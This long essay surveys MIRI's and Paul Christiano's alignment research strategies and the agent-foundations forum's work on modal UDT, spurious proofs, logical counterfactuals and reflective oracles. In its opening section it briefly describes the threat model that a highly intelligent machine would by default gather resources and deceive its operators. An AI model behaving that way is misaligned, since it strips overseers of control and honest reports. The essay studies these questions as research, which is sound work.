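The same newsletter issue recommended two posts by Taylor about whether the research was worth doing. In the earlier one, she tried to explain why MIRI and Christiano had chosen different directions. She used "MIRI" as shorthand for the views of Yudkowsky, Fallenstein and Soares, and checked with Soares that she had described his views correctly.

Christiano and MIRI both thought that a highly intelligent machine could have almost any goal, that it would by default gather resources and deceive its operators, and that patching one failure would usually lead to another. They disagreed about which machines to study. Christiano wanted to align "messy" systems, such as those that training produces without anyone designing their reasoning, while MIRI wanted to work out principles that people could use to design a system's reasoning.

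MIRI started from the idea that people who are confused about a subject should find out why before they build anything on it. A developer could train a neural network to predict which mathematical statements are true, and it might do well, but the developer would be no closer to knowing how a reasoner should handle logical uncertainty, because the answer would be hidden inside the network. Taylor contrasted this with minimax, a method for playing games in which a program picks the move that leaves it best off against the opponent's best reply. People can follow every step and see why the program picks a move. MIRI hoped to find a similarly understandable method for intelligence in general, and doubted that anyone could have good reason to trust a machine without one.

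Christiano expected most technical problems to be either solvable or impossible for a reason that somebody could find. He therefore proposed to take whatever techniques AI developers were using and look for aligned versions that worked equally well. If he failed, he hoped to learn exactly why, which might persuade developers that the technique was dangerous. Safety researchers were a small part of the field, so they were unlikely to invent a better kind of AI than everyone else. If their safe system was much weaker than its rivals, few people would use it.

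His plan also depended on people being able to supervise far more work than they could do themselves. Taylor gave a rough formula in which X hours of human effort could oversee about X^(3/2) hours of work by a machine, so 100 hours of supervision would cover 1,000 hours of work, and 10,000 hours would cover a million. The supervisors could use machines they already trusted to help check the next ones. The formula came from an idealised model of learning, which Taylor described as impractical, so it shows that this kind of supervision is possible in principle but gives little indication of how much effort it would take in practice.

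Taylor found both sets of intuitions at least somewhat compelling. MIRI had to hope that intelligence has simple principles, although Christiano could point out that deep learning had succeeded where many attempts to write down the rules of good reasoning had failed. Christiano, for his part, had to hope that people could supervise reasoning they didn't understand.

### The case for MIRI's research

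Taylor's other post came out of conversations with Soares and the Oxford researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt. It set out the argument for "highly reliable agent design", the name Soares and Fallenstein had used in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* for the part of MIRI's agenda that covers world-models, decision theory, logical uncertainty and self-trust.

Taylor distinguished the reasoning that a system's designers understand from reasoning that arises inside it without their understanding. In AlphaGo, the program that plays the board game Go, the designers understand the search through possible moves and the method of training. They don't understand in the same way how the trained network judges a move. The argument then has five steps:

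1. The first AI systems able to change the course of history will be good at planning, that is, at choosing actions by predicting their consequences.
2. If AI develops as it normally would, the designers won't understand how this planning works.
3. So the planning will take place in parts of the system that they don't understand.
4. Planning that arises in this way will probably come with more or less random goals, which will conflict with human interests.
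5. So the first such systems will cause a catastrophe.

Cotton-Barratt doubted the first step most. AlphaGo predicts the consequences of moves within the game but not outside it, and the first systems powerful enough to matter might be limited in the same way. Taylor was also somewhat sceptical of this step, and thought it depended on how large an advantage general planning would give a project over its rivals. On the fourth step, Cotton-Barratt suspected that training would push a system's goals towards something reasonable. Taylor answered that machines with very different goals have the same reasons to perform well in training, so good performance is little evidence of what their goals are. This is a strong reply, though she conceded that a goal might turn out right if success at the task directly decided which systems survived.

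Soares expected that people could build a powerful machine without understanding good reasoning, but that those who did understand it would be better placed to build systems whose planning they could inspect. He was correcting a common reading of MIRI's position, which was that developers needed this understanding first. If that were true, he said, he would be less worried, because nobody could build a powerful machine by accident.

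Even if all five steps hold, they don't show that decision theory or logical uncertainty is the right place to start. Taylor acknowledged that the choice of topics rested mostly on intuitions that were hard to argue for explicitly. She also noted that existing programs dealt with small pieces of logical uncertainty without a full theory, and that this hadn't caused trouble so far. The choice of topics was the weakest part of MIRI's case, because the argument supports any research that makes a machine's planning easier to understand, including the direct study of neural networks.

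### Replies from Kosoy and Wei Dai

Kosoy thought the choice between messy and principled systems was a false one, and that researchers needed to be able to prove an algorithm was safe, or at least state a precise conjecture with plenty of evidence behind it. Another participant, probably Taylor, agreed and suggested that the real question was whether to start from other people's algorithms or invent new ones.

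Christiano did not think safety always required a new mathematical theory. He imagined a system that is intelligent only because it imitates intelligent people, so nobody would have reason to expect it to pursue inhuman goals. One objection was that such a system would be no more capable than a human, and another was that a learned imitation might go wrong in ways its makers didn't notice. Christiano admitted that nobody yet knew how to build such a system that could compete with other AI.

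Wei Dai was more pessimistic than either side. He expected aligned machines to cost much more to build and run, and he thought people would need decades to solve the philosophical problems involved in saying what they value. Christiano accepted there would be some extra cost but saw no reason to assume it would be 1,000% rather than 0.1%.

Christiano addressed the philosophical problems with what he called a very crude model. Let P₁ be the chance that humanity learns to coordinate before dangerous AI arrives, and P₂ the chance that it does so before the next great hazard after AI, whether a weapon or a philosophical mistake. If there were no later hazard, solving AI control would be worth 1 − P₁. With a later hazard, it is worth P₂ − P₁, because control only helps if people then coordinate in time. If P₁ is 20% and P₂ is 60%, the value falls from 0.8 to 0.4. Christiano argued that the value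 would fall by no more than half, so Wei Dai's worry could not make his own research much less valuable.

Wei Dai thought this estimate far too hopeful. Nearly everyone, including a machine with bad goals, has reason to stop a weapon from destroying everything. But if aligned machines had to wait while people worked out difficult questions, machines with bad goals could use the delay to get ahead. Christiano's model treats the two hazards alike despite this difference. Another participant pointed out that Yudkowsky no longer wanted the first advanced AI to settle what humanity values, and preferred one built for a limited task. Wei Dai replied that if the aim was to buy time for the philosophy, he might disagree with MIRI much less than he had thought.

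Doubts about the research also appeared outside the forum. The head of technical AI safety work at the foundation Open Philanthropy wrote in *My current thoughts on MIRI’s “highly reliable agent design” work* that the foundation had expressed strong reservations about MIRI's research when it gave MIRI a grant. In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano* (2019), Christiano remained more optimistic about advanced AI than MIRI's researchers, partly because he thought any given problem was unlikely to reduce the value of humanity's future by as much as a tenth.

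Taylor eventually left both camps. She later said she had left MIRI partly because she disliked its security policies and thought open discussion of abstract ideas mattered more, and partly because she expected advanced AI to take longer. She no longer considered aligning a superintelligence with human values a priority, and had come to think it was impossible.

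## Decision theory by proof search

A program that can read its own source code can decide what to do by proving theorems about itself. The forum's early decision theory grew out of work on games between such programs. In *Robust Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma*, Barasz, Christiano and colleagues (2014) used provability logic to build programs that can cooperate with one another even when their code differs, and that never cooperate with an opponent that defects. Provability logic is a small formal language for reasoning about what Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove. It adds only the symbol □, meaning "PA proves that", to the ordinary logic of "and", "not" and "if".

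cousin_it (2017), in *Using modal fixed points to formalize logical causality*, rewrote UDT in the same language for a single agent facing a decision. The username belongs to Vladimir Slepnev, and the date is about three years too late, judging by the comments. The result became known as modal UDT ("modal" because logicians class □ as a modal operator).

### How modal UDT chooses

The agent has a numbered list of actions and a list of possible outcomes, ranked from best to worst. In Fallenstein's version it then proceeds like this:

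1. Start with the best outcome.
2. Go through the actions in order. For each one, check whether PA proves "if I take this action, I get this outcome". Take the first action that passes.
3. If none passes, move to the next-best outcome and repeat step 2.
4. If no action provably leads to any outcome, take action 1 by default.

To reach step 3, the agent has to know that no proof exists, and no ordinary program can always find this out. So modal UDT needs a halting oracle, an imaginary device that reports whether a given program will ever finish. A more realistic version searches only for proofs up to a certain length, but it is messier to analyse.

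The definition looks circular, because the agent's action depends on what PA proves about the outcome, and the outcome depends on the agent's action. Slepnev's post shows in miniature why this is harmless. Let A be the sentence "the agent presses the button" and O the sentence "the good outcome happens". The agent presses the button exactly when PA proves that pressing it brings the good outcome:

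A ↔ □(A → O).

If pressing the button, and nothing else, brings the good outcome, O is the same as A. PA trivially proves A → A, so the agent presses the button.

Now suppose the good outcome happens only if the agent leaves the button alone, so that O is ¬A ("not A"). The sentence A → ¬A is equivalent to ¬A, so the equation becomes A ↔ □¬A. If A were true, PA would prove ¬A. PA would then also prove that this proof exists, and from that it would derive A, contradicting ¬A. So if PA is consistent, A is false, the agent leaves the button alone, and it again gets the good outcome.

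An equation like this has exactly one solution, up to provable equivalence, as long as A appears on the right-hand side only inside a □. Slepnev called such a solution a modal fixed point. Fallenstein drew from this a general definition in which a decision theory may refer to actions and outcomes only inside boxes, while a decision problem may refer to actions directly. This means the universe can run the agent, but the agent has to reason about the universe without running it. Fallenstein also posted an implementation of modal UDT that works out what the agent does in a given problem.

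### Proofs that are valid but useless

Suppose an agent may take either a $5 note or a $10 note, but not both. It should take the $10. An agent that relies on proofs can still get this wrong, because in logic "if X, then Y" is true whenever X is false. If the agent takes the $5, then "if the agent takes the $10, it gets nothing" is true, and so is "if the agent takes the $10, it gets a million dollars".

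*An example of self-fulfilling spurious proofs in UDT*, which credits Fallenstein with first noticing the problem, describes an agent that a malicious helper can exploit even though the agent checks the helper's proof. If the proof is valid and shows that a certain action is best, the agent takes that action; otherwise it works the problem out for itself. Let C be the sentence "if the agent takes the $5 it gets $5, and if it takes the $10 it gets $0", and suppose the helper searches for a proof of C and gives the agent any proof it finds.

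1. Suppose PA proves C. The helper finds a proof and passes it on.
2. The proof is valid and ranks the $5 above the $10, so the agent takes the $5.
3. The agent gets $5, which makes the first half of C true. It does not take the $10, which makes the second half true as well.
4. So if PA proves C, then C is true. PA can follow this reasoning, and by Löb's theorem it proves C.

The helper therefore finds its proof, and the agent takes the $5. PA has proved nothing false, but the agent wrongly treated C as information about what it would have gotten by taking the $10.

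Modal UDT avoids this trap because it first searches for a way to get the best outcome. Suppose it considers the $5 note before the $10 note. It looks for a proof of "if I take the $5, I get $10". If one existed, the agent would take the $5 and get $5, so PA would have proved something false. PA does not prove falsehoods, so no such proof exists. The agent moves on to the $10 note, for which "if I take the $10, I get $10" follows directly from the set-up, and takes it.

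If the agent considers the $10 note first, it takes that note immediately. PA can prove this, so PA also proves the spurious but harmless statement "if I take the $5, I get $10". In a comment on Slepnev's post, Fallenstein used this case to correct the claim that spurious statements were never provable. On the problems Slepnev had in mind, the agent either gets the best possible outcome or finds no spurious statements.

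Earlier versions of UDT needed an explicit chicken rule, under which an agent takes any action it proves it won't take. Abram Demski pointed out that modal UDT contains such a rule implicitly. If PA proved that the agent wouldn't take an action, it would also prove that the action led to the best outcome, and the agent would want to take it.

### Why an optimal agent has to play chicken

Tsvi Benson-Tilsen argued that any agent of this kind needs the chicken rule, even though it looks like a trick for blocking bad proofs. His paper, announced in MIRI's *New report* (2014), showed that only playing chicken could guarantee the best result for agents that search for proofs in a simple, known order. He then replaced the paper with a more general argument on the forum.

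Suppose an agent will not take action a if it learns that PA proves it does not take a. Let C be the statement "the agent does not take a". If PA proves C, the agent learns this and does not take a, so C is true. PA can prove this implication, so by Löb's theorem PA also proves C. The agent therefore never takes a, even in a universe where a would give it the most utility, because the argument does not depend on a's utility.

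Benson-Tilsen's full result is that an agent must follow two steps to be optimal in every universe that simply assigns a payoff to each action. It first checks each action in turn and takes any that it provably does not take. If there are none, it takes the action with the highest provable payoff. This procedure is UDT, apart from some freedom in the order of checking.

The result assumes that the agent learns about the world only by asking whether an action provably leads to a payoff, and that it reaches a decision whatever consistent answers it receives. A further assumption rules out many universes that contain other agents with the same proof-finding device. In those universes, the agent may be unable to prove anything about the consequences of its actions, because PA cannot rule out that the other agent's device answers "yes" to every question. Benson-Tilsen called these universes the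 most interesting. The result therefore shows that UDT is the only optimal procedure in a setting much simpler than the ones MIRI cared about.

### Fair problems

No decision theory can do well on every problem. Someone could offer $10 to every agent except those that follow UDT, and this would not count against UDT. To exclude such cases, Fallenstein defined a "fair" (technically, "extensional") problem as one in which the outcome depends only on what the agent does, not on how it came to do it. A problem is provably fair if provability logic proves that any two agents that take the same action get the same outcome. Each action i then has a fixed outcome, f(i), though f(i) may be hard to work out.

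*Welcome!* had stated results showing that every decision theory fails on some fair problem, but that UDT succeeds on any given provably fair problem if it can search long enough proofs. Fallenstein, Soares and the philosopher Kenny Easwaran had proved a version of these results with limited proof lengths during Easwaran's two-day visit to MIRI. The proofs on the forum use provability logic, where the strength of the agent's axioms takes the place of proof length.

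The first result adapts an argument by a LessWrong user called drnickbone. For any decision theory, one can build a problem with two actions that contains a copy of that theory facing the same problem. An agent gets $10 if it takes the action the copy doesn't take, and nothing otherwise. The problem is fair because the copy takes one particular action and every agent is paid by the same rule. But an agent that follows the theory always does what its copy does and gets nothing, while an agent that does no reasoning and is built to always take the other action gets $10. Fallenstein called these "evil" problems.

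A commenter, apparently Christiano, objected that an agent could escape by choosing at random, as long as the universe had no access to its random choices. drnickbone had already extended the argument to such agents. In that version, the agent has three actions, and the universe rewards the one it is least likely to take. That action has a probability of at most one third, so the agent wins at most a third of the time, while a rival built to take that action wins every time. The commenter replied that the rival wins only because it can compute for longer than the agent, and that the agent could do just as well if someone told it what the rival was going to do.

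The optimality result shows that better information helps in the same way. Let φ be the list of true facts about the problem: "action 1 leads to f(1)", "action 2 leads to f(2)" and so on. Let modal UDT search for proofs in PA with φ as an extra axiom. Let j\* be the best outcome that any action gives, and let i\* be the first action that gives it. The proof has two parts.

1. **The search can find i\*.** Because the problem is provably fair, an agent that takes i\* gets what anybody else would get for taking i\*. By φ, that is j\*. So there is a proof of "if I take i\*, I get j\*".
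2. **Nothing stops the search earlier.** Suppose the agent first found a proof of "if I take i, I get j", for some other pair that comes earlier in its search. It would then take i. Its axioms are all true, so it would really get j. But j can't be better than j\*, which is the best outcome available. If j is the same as j\*, then i gives the best outcome and comes before i\* on the list, which contradicts the choice of i\*.

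So the agent takes i\*. The obvious objection is that adding φ gives the agent the answer. Fallenstein and Marcello Herreshoff greatly weakened this objection by showing that the agent doesn't need separate axioms for each problem. It is enough to add axioms stating that PA is consistent, that PA with this axiom is consistent, and so on for a finite number of levels, because every sentence that can come up in such a problem can be proved or disproved at some level.

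Suppose action 1 pays $10 if PA is consistent, and action 2 pays $10 if it isn't. PA can't prove its own consistency, so an agent that relies on PA alone can choose wrongly. An agent that also has "PA is consistent" as an axiom takes action 1.

The two results are compatible because they order their conditions differently. Every version of UDT has an evil problem, a fair problem that it can't solve. A version with enough further axioms solves that problem but has an evil problem of its own. The theorem gives an agent no way to know in advance how many levels it will need.

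*Improving the modal UDT optimality result* proves a stronger statement, which it credits to "Paul", presumably Christiano. On any provably fair problem, modal UDT does at least as well as a rival decision theory if it can prove what the rival does and what the rival gets. If the rival takes action i and gets j, fairness means that any agent that takes i gets j. Modal UDT can prove this about itself, so its search ends at j or at something better. This standard is more useful than perfection because UDT only has to match rivals whose actions and outcomes it can prove.

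The commenter also suspected that results in provability logic would have to be translated back into a more conventional setting before many people appreciated them. But the formality was useful because, as Fallenstein noted, it made clear that certain results hold only for fair problems.

### Problems that predict the agent

The fairness condition excludes the problems that first made people want a new decision theory. In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts money in a box only if it expects the agent to leave a second box alone, so the payoff depends on the prediction as well as the agent's choice. For modal agents, a prediction is a proof about what the agent will do, and Patrick LaVictoire found that Fallenstein's guarantee fails when a problem includes such a prediction. No modal decision theory can solve both problems in one particular pair, even though each is easy to solve separately.

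A discussion under *PA+100 cannot always predict modal UDT* illustrates this with a family of problems. One problem pays $10 if PA proves that the agent takes action 1, and a second pays $10 if PA proves that it takes action 2. An agent built always to take action 1 wins the first, and one built always to take action 2 wins the second. If PA were inconsistent, it would prove everything, so every statement of the form "PA proves X" would be true. The choice made by any given modal decision theory depends only on whether such statements are true, so the theory would take the same action in both problems. Suppose this is action 1.

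To win the second problem, the theory needs PA to prove that it takes action 2. But PA proves that the theory takes action 1 if PA is inconsistent. A proof that the theory takes action 2 would therefore let PA prove its own consistency, which Gödel's theorem rules out, so the theory loses. This is a worse failure than losing an evil problem, which has to contain a copy of the agent it defeats. These two problems are the same for every agent, and they require only that the agent be predictable in the right way.

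### Why conditioning is not enough

A deterministic agent takes only one of the actions it compares, so assuming that it takes another contradicts the facts about its own code. A "logical counterfactual" is a statement of what would happen if the agent took an action that it does not take. Spurious proofs are a problem because "if" in formal logic does not express such statements.

One alternative is to use probability. The agent could work out the expected payoff of an action by conditioning, which means looking only at the possibilities in which it takes that action. Soares argued in an early forum post that this is not enough. Part of the difficulty is arithmetical. The probability of getting outcome o given action a is

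P(o given a) = P(o and a) ÷ P(a),

and if the agent has proved that it won't take a, then P(a) is zero and the expression is undefined. Demski noted that the chicken rule prevents this by ensuring that an agent never proves such a thing about itself.

Giving each action a small probability avoids dividing by zero, but the answers can still be wrong. Suppose an agent facing the two notes believes that it would take the $10 only if its hardware malfunctioned, and that in a malfunction it would drop the note nine times out of ten. Because it treats taking the $10 as evidence of a malfunction, instead of working out what taking the $10 would cause, it expects that action to yield 0.1 × $10 = $1. It therefore takes the $5, and its belief that it would take the $10 only in a malfunction remains accurate.

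In *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, Soares and Fallenstein argued that a decision theory for agents that are part of their environment has to handle such logically impossible suppositions. They discussed one approach based on proof search and another based on graphical models (diagrams of what depends on what). In *Functional Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky and Soares (2017) later argued that evidential decision theory, which rates actions by conditioning on them, errs because it uses conditional probabilities as counterfactuals. In their own theory, an agent considers what would follow if its decision procedure gave a different output. This is a logical counterfactual, so nobody can turn the theory into a program without a good account of logical counterfactuals.

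The choice of counterfactual also changes how bad evil problems look. Fallenstein's fairness results compare the agent with a different agent put in its place, and by that standard the victim of an evil problem could have won $10. One can instead ask what the same agent would have got by choosing differently. By that standard the agent made no mistake, because its copy would have chosen differently too and the agent would still have got nothing.

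### Fallenstein's counterexample

Fallenstein then found a problem where modal UDT does badly by either standard. Action 2 always pays $5. Action 1 pays $10, unless PA proves that the agent does not take action 1, in which case it pays $0. PA proves only true things, so if an agent takes action 1, PA has no proof that it doesn't. An agent built to always take action 1 therefore gets $10, but modal UDT takes action 2 and gets $5.

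Let A₁ be the sentence "the agent takes action 1", and let C be the sentence A₁ → □¬A₁, or "if the agent takes action 1, PA proves that it doesn't". The argument again relies on Löb's theorem.

1. Suppose PA proves C. By the rules of the problem, taking action 1 when PA proves that the agent doesn't take it pays $0. So PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets $0".
2. Suppose also that the agent takes action 1. PA easily proves "if the agent takes action 2, it gets $5", so the search stops there at the latest. The agent can have picked action 1 only by finding a proof, before that point, that action 1 leads to $10 or to $5.
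3. PA then proves that action 1 leads to $0 and also that it leads to some other amount. Both can be true only if the agent doesn't take action 1, so PA proves ¬A₁.
4. Steps 2 and 3 lead from A₁ to □¬A₁, which is C. So if PA proves C, then C is true, and by Löb's theorem PA proves C.

PA therefore proves that action 1 leads to $0. If the agent took action 1, C would give a proof that it doesn't take action 1, and PA would have proved something false. So the agent takes action 2 and gets $5.

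Fallenstein traced the error to the chicken rule. In effect, modal UDT evaluates an action by considering every imaginary world that PA can't rule out in which the agent takes that action. In all such worlds where the agent takes action 1, it does so because it has "proved" that it wouldn't, which triggers the implicit chicken rule. Those are exactly the worlds where action 1 pays nothing. So the chicken rule, which protects the agent in the problem of the two notes, costs it $5 here.

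One could answer that the payoff depends on what PA proves about the agent, so the problem is probably not fair in Fallenstein's sense, and the optimality theorem doesn't guarantee success on it. Fallenstein accepted this but saw a deeper fault. An agent that can't work out the consequences of its actions has some warning that its choice may be poor. In this problem, PA proves exactly one payoff for each action, so the agent gets no such warning. Fallenstein's proof applies to agents that use PA, and one can build a similar problem for agents that use a stronger system.

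### Do shorter proofs mark the right counterfactuals?

At a MIRI decision theory workshop on 4–6 May, apparently in 2015, Scott Garrabrant proposed a way to separate good counterfactuals from spurious ones. He conjectured that Y is what would really follow from X when "if X, then Y" has a much shorter proof than "if X, then not Y". In the problem of the two notes, the agent takes the $10. "If it takes the $5, it gets $5" has a short proof directly from the set-up. A proof of the spurious "if it takes the $5, it gets $10" has to show that the agent doesn't take the $5, which means working through the agent's whole search.

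Most people at the workshop thought the conjecture had to be wrong, but they couldn't find a good counterexample and began calling it the "Trolljecture". Garrabrant deliberately left "much shorter" and "what would really follow" undefined, because defining the second phrase precisely would have solved many open problems. He also didn't specify a proof system, so that nobody could refute the conjecture merely by picking one too weak to prove the obvious answer.

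Sam Eisenstat found a counterexample in a comment on the forum, then simplified it in *A Counterexample to an Informal Conjecture on Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals*. Action 2 pays $5. Action 1 pays $10 if PA is consistent and $0 if it isn't. The agent takes action 1 if PA proves "if I take action 1, I get $10", and otherwise takes action 2. PA is consistent, so action 1 ought to bring $10. But PA proves that it brings $0:

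1. Suppose the agent takes action 1 and does not get $0. Let T be the theory that adds this supposition to PA.
2. In T, PA must be consistent, because otherwise action 1 would have paid $0.
3. In T, the agent's search must have succeeded, because otherwise it would have taken action 2. So PA proves "if the agent takes action 1, it gets $10". PA can see that this proof exists, so it also proves that the agent takes action 1, and hence that it gets $10.
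4. So T shows that PA is consistent and that PA proves the supposition in step 1. Adding a sentence that PA already proves can't make it inconsistent, so T has shown that T is consistent.
5. By Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, only an inconsistent theory proves its own consistency. So T is inconsistent, which means that PA refutes the supposition.

PA has no proof of "if the agent takes action 1, it gets $10", so comparing proof lengths selects the wrong counterfactual. Eisenstat also adapted the example so that both proofs exist. If the agent only considers proofs of up to n symbols, the length of the proof of the wrong answer grows in proportion to the logarithm of n, while any proof of the right answer is longer than n symbols.

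In a reply to the original comment, Fallenstein wrote that the 10, 5 and 0 problem also refuted the conjecture, for the same reason. Fallenstein was unsure whether the argument needed PA to be sound, and Eisenstat showed that consistency was enough. If PA proved that the agent wouldn't take action 1, the chicken rule would make the agent take it. Because the rule can be expressed in PA, PA would also prove that the agent takes action 1, and so would be inconsistent.

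Eisenstat considered whether PA's answer might be right after all, because counterfactuals may depend on what the reasoner knows and PA can't prove its own consistency. But PA should then leave open what action 1 would bring. Instead, its answer treats the agent's choice as if it could make arithmetic inconsistent. Another commenter defended this reading but said they mostly didn't believe it.

Eisenstat's diagnosis was that the proof runs backwards, because step 3 goes from the agent's action to the search that caused it. Someone who asks what would have happened if a driver had turned left doesn't usually conclude that the road must have been different. In ordinary causal models, one handles this by cutting the links between an event and its causes before working out its effects, but Eisenstat pointed out that nobody had a good equivalent for logic. The diagnosis seems right, and it explains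 why proof length was a poor guide, since a short proof may run from cause to effect or from effect to cause.

*Proof Length and Logical Counterfactuals Revisited* tried to repair the idea after a later workshop. The new version deliberately starts from contradictory premises, such as "PA is consistent" and "the agent takes action 1" in Eisenstat's example. Every statement can be proved from contradictory premises, but some proofs are shorter than others. A statement scores close to 1 if it has a short proof from the premises and the shortest proof of its negation is much longer. "The agent gets $10" now has a short proof, which just reads off the rules, while the proof of "the agent gets $0" is longer because it has to use Gödel's theorem. This gives the right answer in Eisenstat's example. According to a note later added to the top of the post, Eisenstat found a counterexample to this version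 too.

### Later work

The idea of using proof length survived these refutations. *Counterfactual Induction* builds it into a variant of logical induction, a method of assigning probabilities to mathematical statements, to give definite answers about impossible worlds. This required a more general notion of probability. Definite answers are an improvement, but Eisenstat's objection was that short proofs can lead to the wrong ones.

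Others doubted that there was anything to define. *two alternatives to logical counterfactuals* imagines a robot that learns its own source code, takes action X, and later simulates the code and finds that it outputs X. Asking what would have happened if the robot had taken Y means asking about a world in which code that outputs X outputs Y instead. One participant in the debate over Garrabrant's conjecture had suggested a more practical way to avoid this difficulty, which was to work directly on problems in which a predictor with limited computing power tries to foresee what a more powerful agent will do. These problems have a clear standard of success, which is whether the agent gets the money, whereas a definition of counterfactuals can only be checked against people's intuitions.

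By 2025, some work on UDT had moved from proofs to probabilities. Demski (2025), in *Understanding Trust*, studied when agents keep their properties as they change. This is the problem of trusting a successor, which Löb's theorem makes hard for agents that act only on proofs. Armstrong had noticed in 2013 that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities, but he hadn't shown that such agents keep their properties. Demski sketched basic results of this kind for agents that maximise expected utility, including several versions of UDT.

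## Reflective oracles: agents that can model one another

The forum's contributors also studied how an agent that reasons with probabilities instead of proofs could predict a world containing other agents as capable as itself. They started from Solomonoff induction, which AIXI uses to predict a sequence of bits by weighing every program that might be producing it. A program ℓ bits long starts with a weight of about 2^−ℓ. The predictor then raises or lowers each program's weight according to how well it predicts the bits that arrive. If one of the programs is producing the sequence, the predictions become accurate.

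### A predictor missing from its own list

No program can carry out Solomonoff induction exactly, because some of the candidate programs run forever without producing their next bit, and no general method can identify them all. So the predictor is not one of the programs it considers. As Taylor explained in her digest, if the environment contains a Solomonoff predictor and responds to its forecasts, no program produces that environment, and the predictor's accuracy is no longer guaranteed. AIXI has the same problem when its environment contains another AIXI.

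Giving the predictor more computing power doesn't solve the problem. With a halting oracle, like the one modal UDT needs, it can predict ordinary programs, but the other agents in its world may have halting oracles too, and it would need something stronger to predict them. Kusum (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles*, describes how this happens with any deterministic oracle, because the best predictor for the matching class of hypotheses needs more than that oracle to compute its forecasts.

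Fallenstein thought the problem came from the ideal of a perfect Bayesian reasoner, not from AIXI specifically. Any such reasoner has to know everything that happens in each possible world, including its own actions.

Matching Pennies shows why this is too much to ask. Two players each choose heads or tails. The first wins a dollar if the choices match, and the second wins if they differ. Suppose both players are deterministic programs with access to each other's source code. If the first player were certain to choose heads, the second would predict this and choose tails. But the first would predict that and choose tails as well, and so on, so no pair of choices is stable. If each player runs the other's code to find out what it will do, each simulates the other's simulation and neither finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) quotes Binmore's view that this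 is the sense in which perfect rationality is an unattainable ideal.

Game theorists avoid this difficulty by letting players randomise. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can do better by changing strategy while the others keep theirs. Every game with finitely many players and options has at least one such equilibrium if the players may randomise. In the equilibrium of Matching Pennies, each player tosses a fair coin. But the theory requires a list of the players, and real players are ordinary parts of the world, like rocks and clouds. Fallenstein wanted a theory that allowed randomising but didn't require such a list.

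### What the oracle answers

Let M be a program that can toss coins and consult an oracle O, and that always finishes with an output of 0 or 1. Write P(M) for the probability that it outputs 1. The oracle answers questions of the form "Is P(M) greater than p?", where p is a fraction between 0 and 1, by these rules:

- If P(M) is greater than p, the answer is yes.
- If P(M) is less than p, the answer is no.
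- If P(M) equals p, the oracle may answer at random, with any probability of saying yes.

An oracle is reflective if it obeys these rules for every such program, including programs that consult the same oracle. Each answer is an independent draw, even when a program repeats a question.

Because the oracle can randomise its answers, it avoids a paradox. Suppose a program M queries the oracle on whether P(M) is greater than ½, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if it is no. If the oracle answers yes with probability x, then P(M) = 1 − x.

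1. Suppose P(M) is greater than ½. The oracle must say yes, so x = 1 and P(M) = 0, a contradiction.
2. Suppose P(M) is less than ½. The oracle must say no, so x = 0 and P(M) = 1, another contradiction.
3. So P(M) = ½, which makes x = ½ too. The rules allow this, because P(M) equals the threshold.

The program's output and the oracle's answer must therefore both be fair coin tosses. They are fair only because the threshold is ½. If the program asks about ⅓ instead, the same reasoning gives P(M) = ⅓ and x = ⅔.

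A program that outputs 1 when the oracle answers yes and 0 when it answers no has the reverse problem. Here P(M) = x, and with a threshold of ½ the rules allow x to be 0, ½ or 1. So there are many reflective oracles, and they can give different answers about the same program.

### Why reflective oracles exist

Fallenstein's existence proof starts with an arbitrary oracle O, whose answers may be wrong. The reflections of O are the oracles that would correctly describe programs that run with O. A reflective oracle is a reflection of itself. To show that one exists, Fallenstein used an infinite-dimensional version of Kakutani's fixed-point theorem, a standard tool for proving that Nash equilibria exist.

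The program that does the opposite shows how this works. Suppose O says yes to the program's question with probability x. If x is below ½, the program outputs 1 more than half the time, so a reflection of O must say yes with probability 1. If x is above ½, a reflection must say yes with probability 0. We can graph the reflection's probability of saying yes against x, and a fixed point is where the graph meets the diagonal. At exactly ½, the reflection may say yes with any probability, so a vertical line joins the two halves of the graph and meets the diagonal at ½. Without that line, there would be no fixed point.

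The general proof also requires that small changes in the oracle's answers cause only small changes in a program's behaviour. This is true because a program that is certain to finish will, with high probability, finish within some number of steps, during which it can ask only finitely many different questions. About ten years later, Cole Wyeth, a researcher then working on the subject, commented on one of Fallenstein's posts that the proof relied on a further technical property of the space of oracles. The space has that property, so the theorem holds.

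### From one question to a Nash equilibrium

An agent can use the oracle to choose between two actions without simulating anybody. Let u₀ and u₁ be the expected utilities of actions 0 and 1, on a scale from 0 to 1. Now write a program E that works out what happens after each action and tosses a weighted coin, so that it outputs 1 with probability

P(E) = (u₁ − u₀ + 1) ÷ 2.

This is above ½ exactly when action 1 is better. The agent asks the oracle whether P(E) is greater than ½, and takes action 1 if the answer is yes and action 0 if it is no. For example, if action 0 pays $20, action 1 pays $15, and $20 counts as 1, then P(E) = (0.75 − 1 + 1) ÷ 2 = 0.375, so the oracle answers no and the agent takes the $20. An agent with more actions can compare them two at a time.

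Because the agent asks only one question and then stops, other programs can include it in their models of the world without getting into a loop. Two such agents can therefore play Matching Pennies. Let a and b be the probabilities that the first and second players choose heads. The first player wins if the choices match, so its question reduces to "Is b greater than ½?" The second wins if they differ, so its question reduces to "Is 1 − a greater than ½?" If b were above ½, the first player would always choose heads, so the second would always choose tails and b would be 0. If b were below ½, the first would always choose tails, so the second would always choose heads and b would be 1. Both cases are contradictions, so b must be ½, and by similar reasoning a is ½. The randomness comes from the oracle's answers, not from either player deciding to toss a coin.

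In *Reflective Oracles*, Fallenstein and colleagues proved this for any number of such players with two actions each. The oracle answers the players' questions correctly if and only if their probabilities of acting form a Nash equilibrium. Every Nash equilibrium of such a game also comes from some reflective oracle. Many oracles give the same equilibrium, because each oracle also answers countless questions unrelated to that game. Fallenstein had explained this in reply to a comment on the first post, though Taylor's digest later called the correspondence one-to-one.

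They also showed how to get an oracle's answers from a game. Suppose there are n questions about programs, and each program consults the oracle at most B times and only on those questions. One can then build a game with n × (2B + 1) players whose Nash equilibria give correct answers to all n questions. With three questions and at most two consultations per program, the game has 15 players. Each question has a main player, whose probability of choosing action 1 is the probability that the oracle answers yes. A variant of Matching Pennies forces other players to copy that probability accurately, so each consultation gets a fresh random answer. Any algorithm that finds Nash equilibria can therefore find the oracle's answers to a finite set of questions of this kind.

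### How the idea developed on the forum

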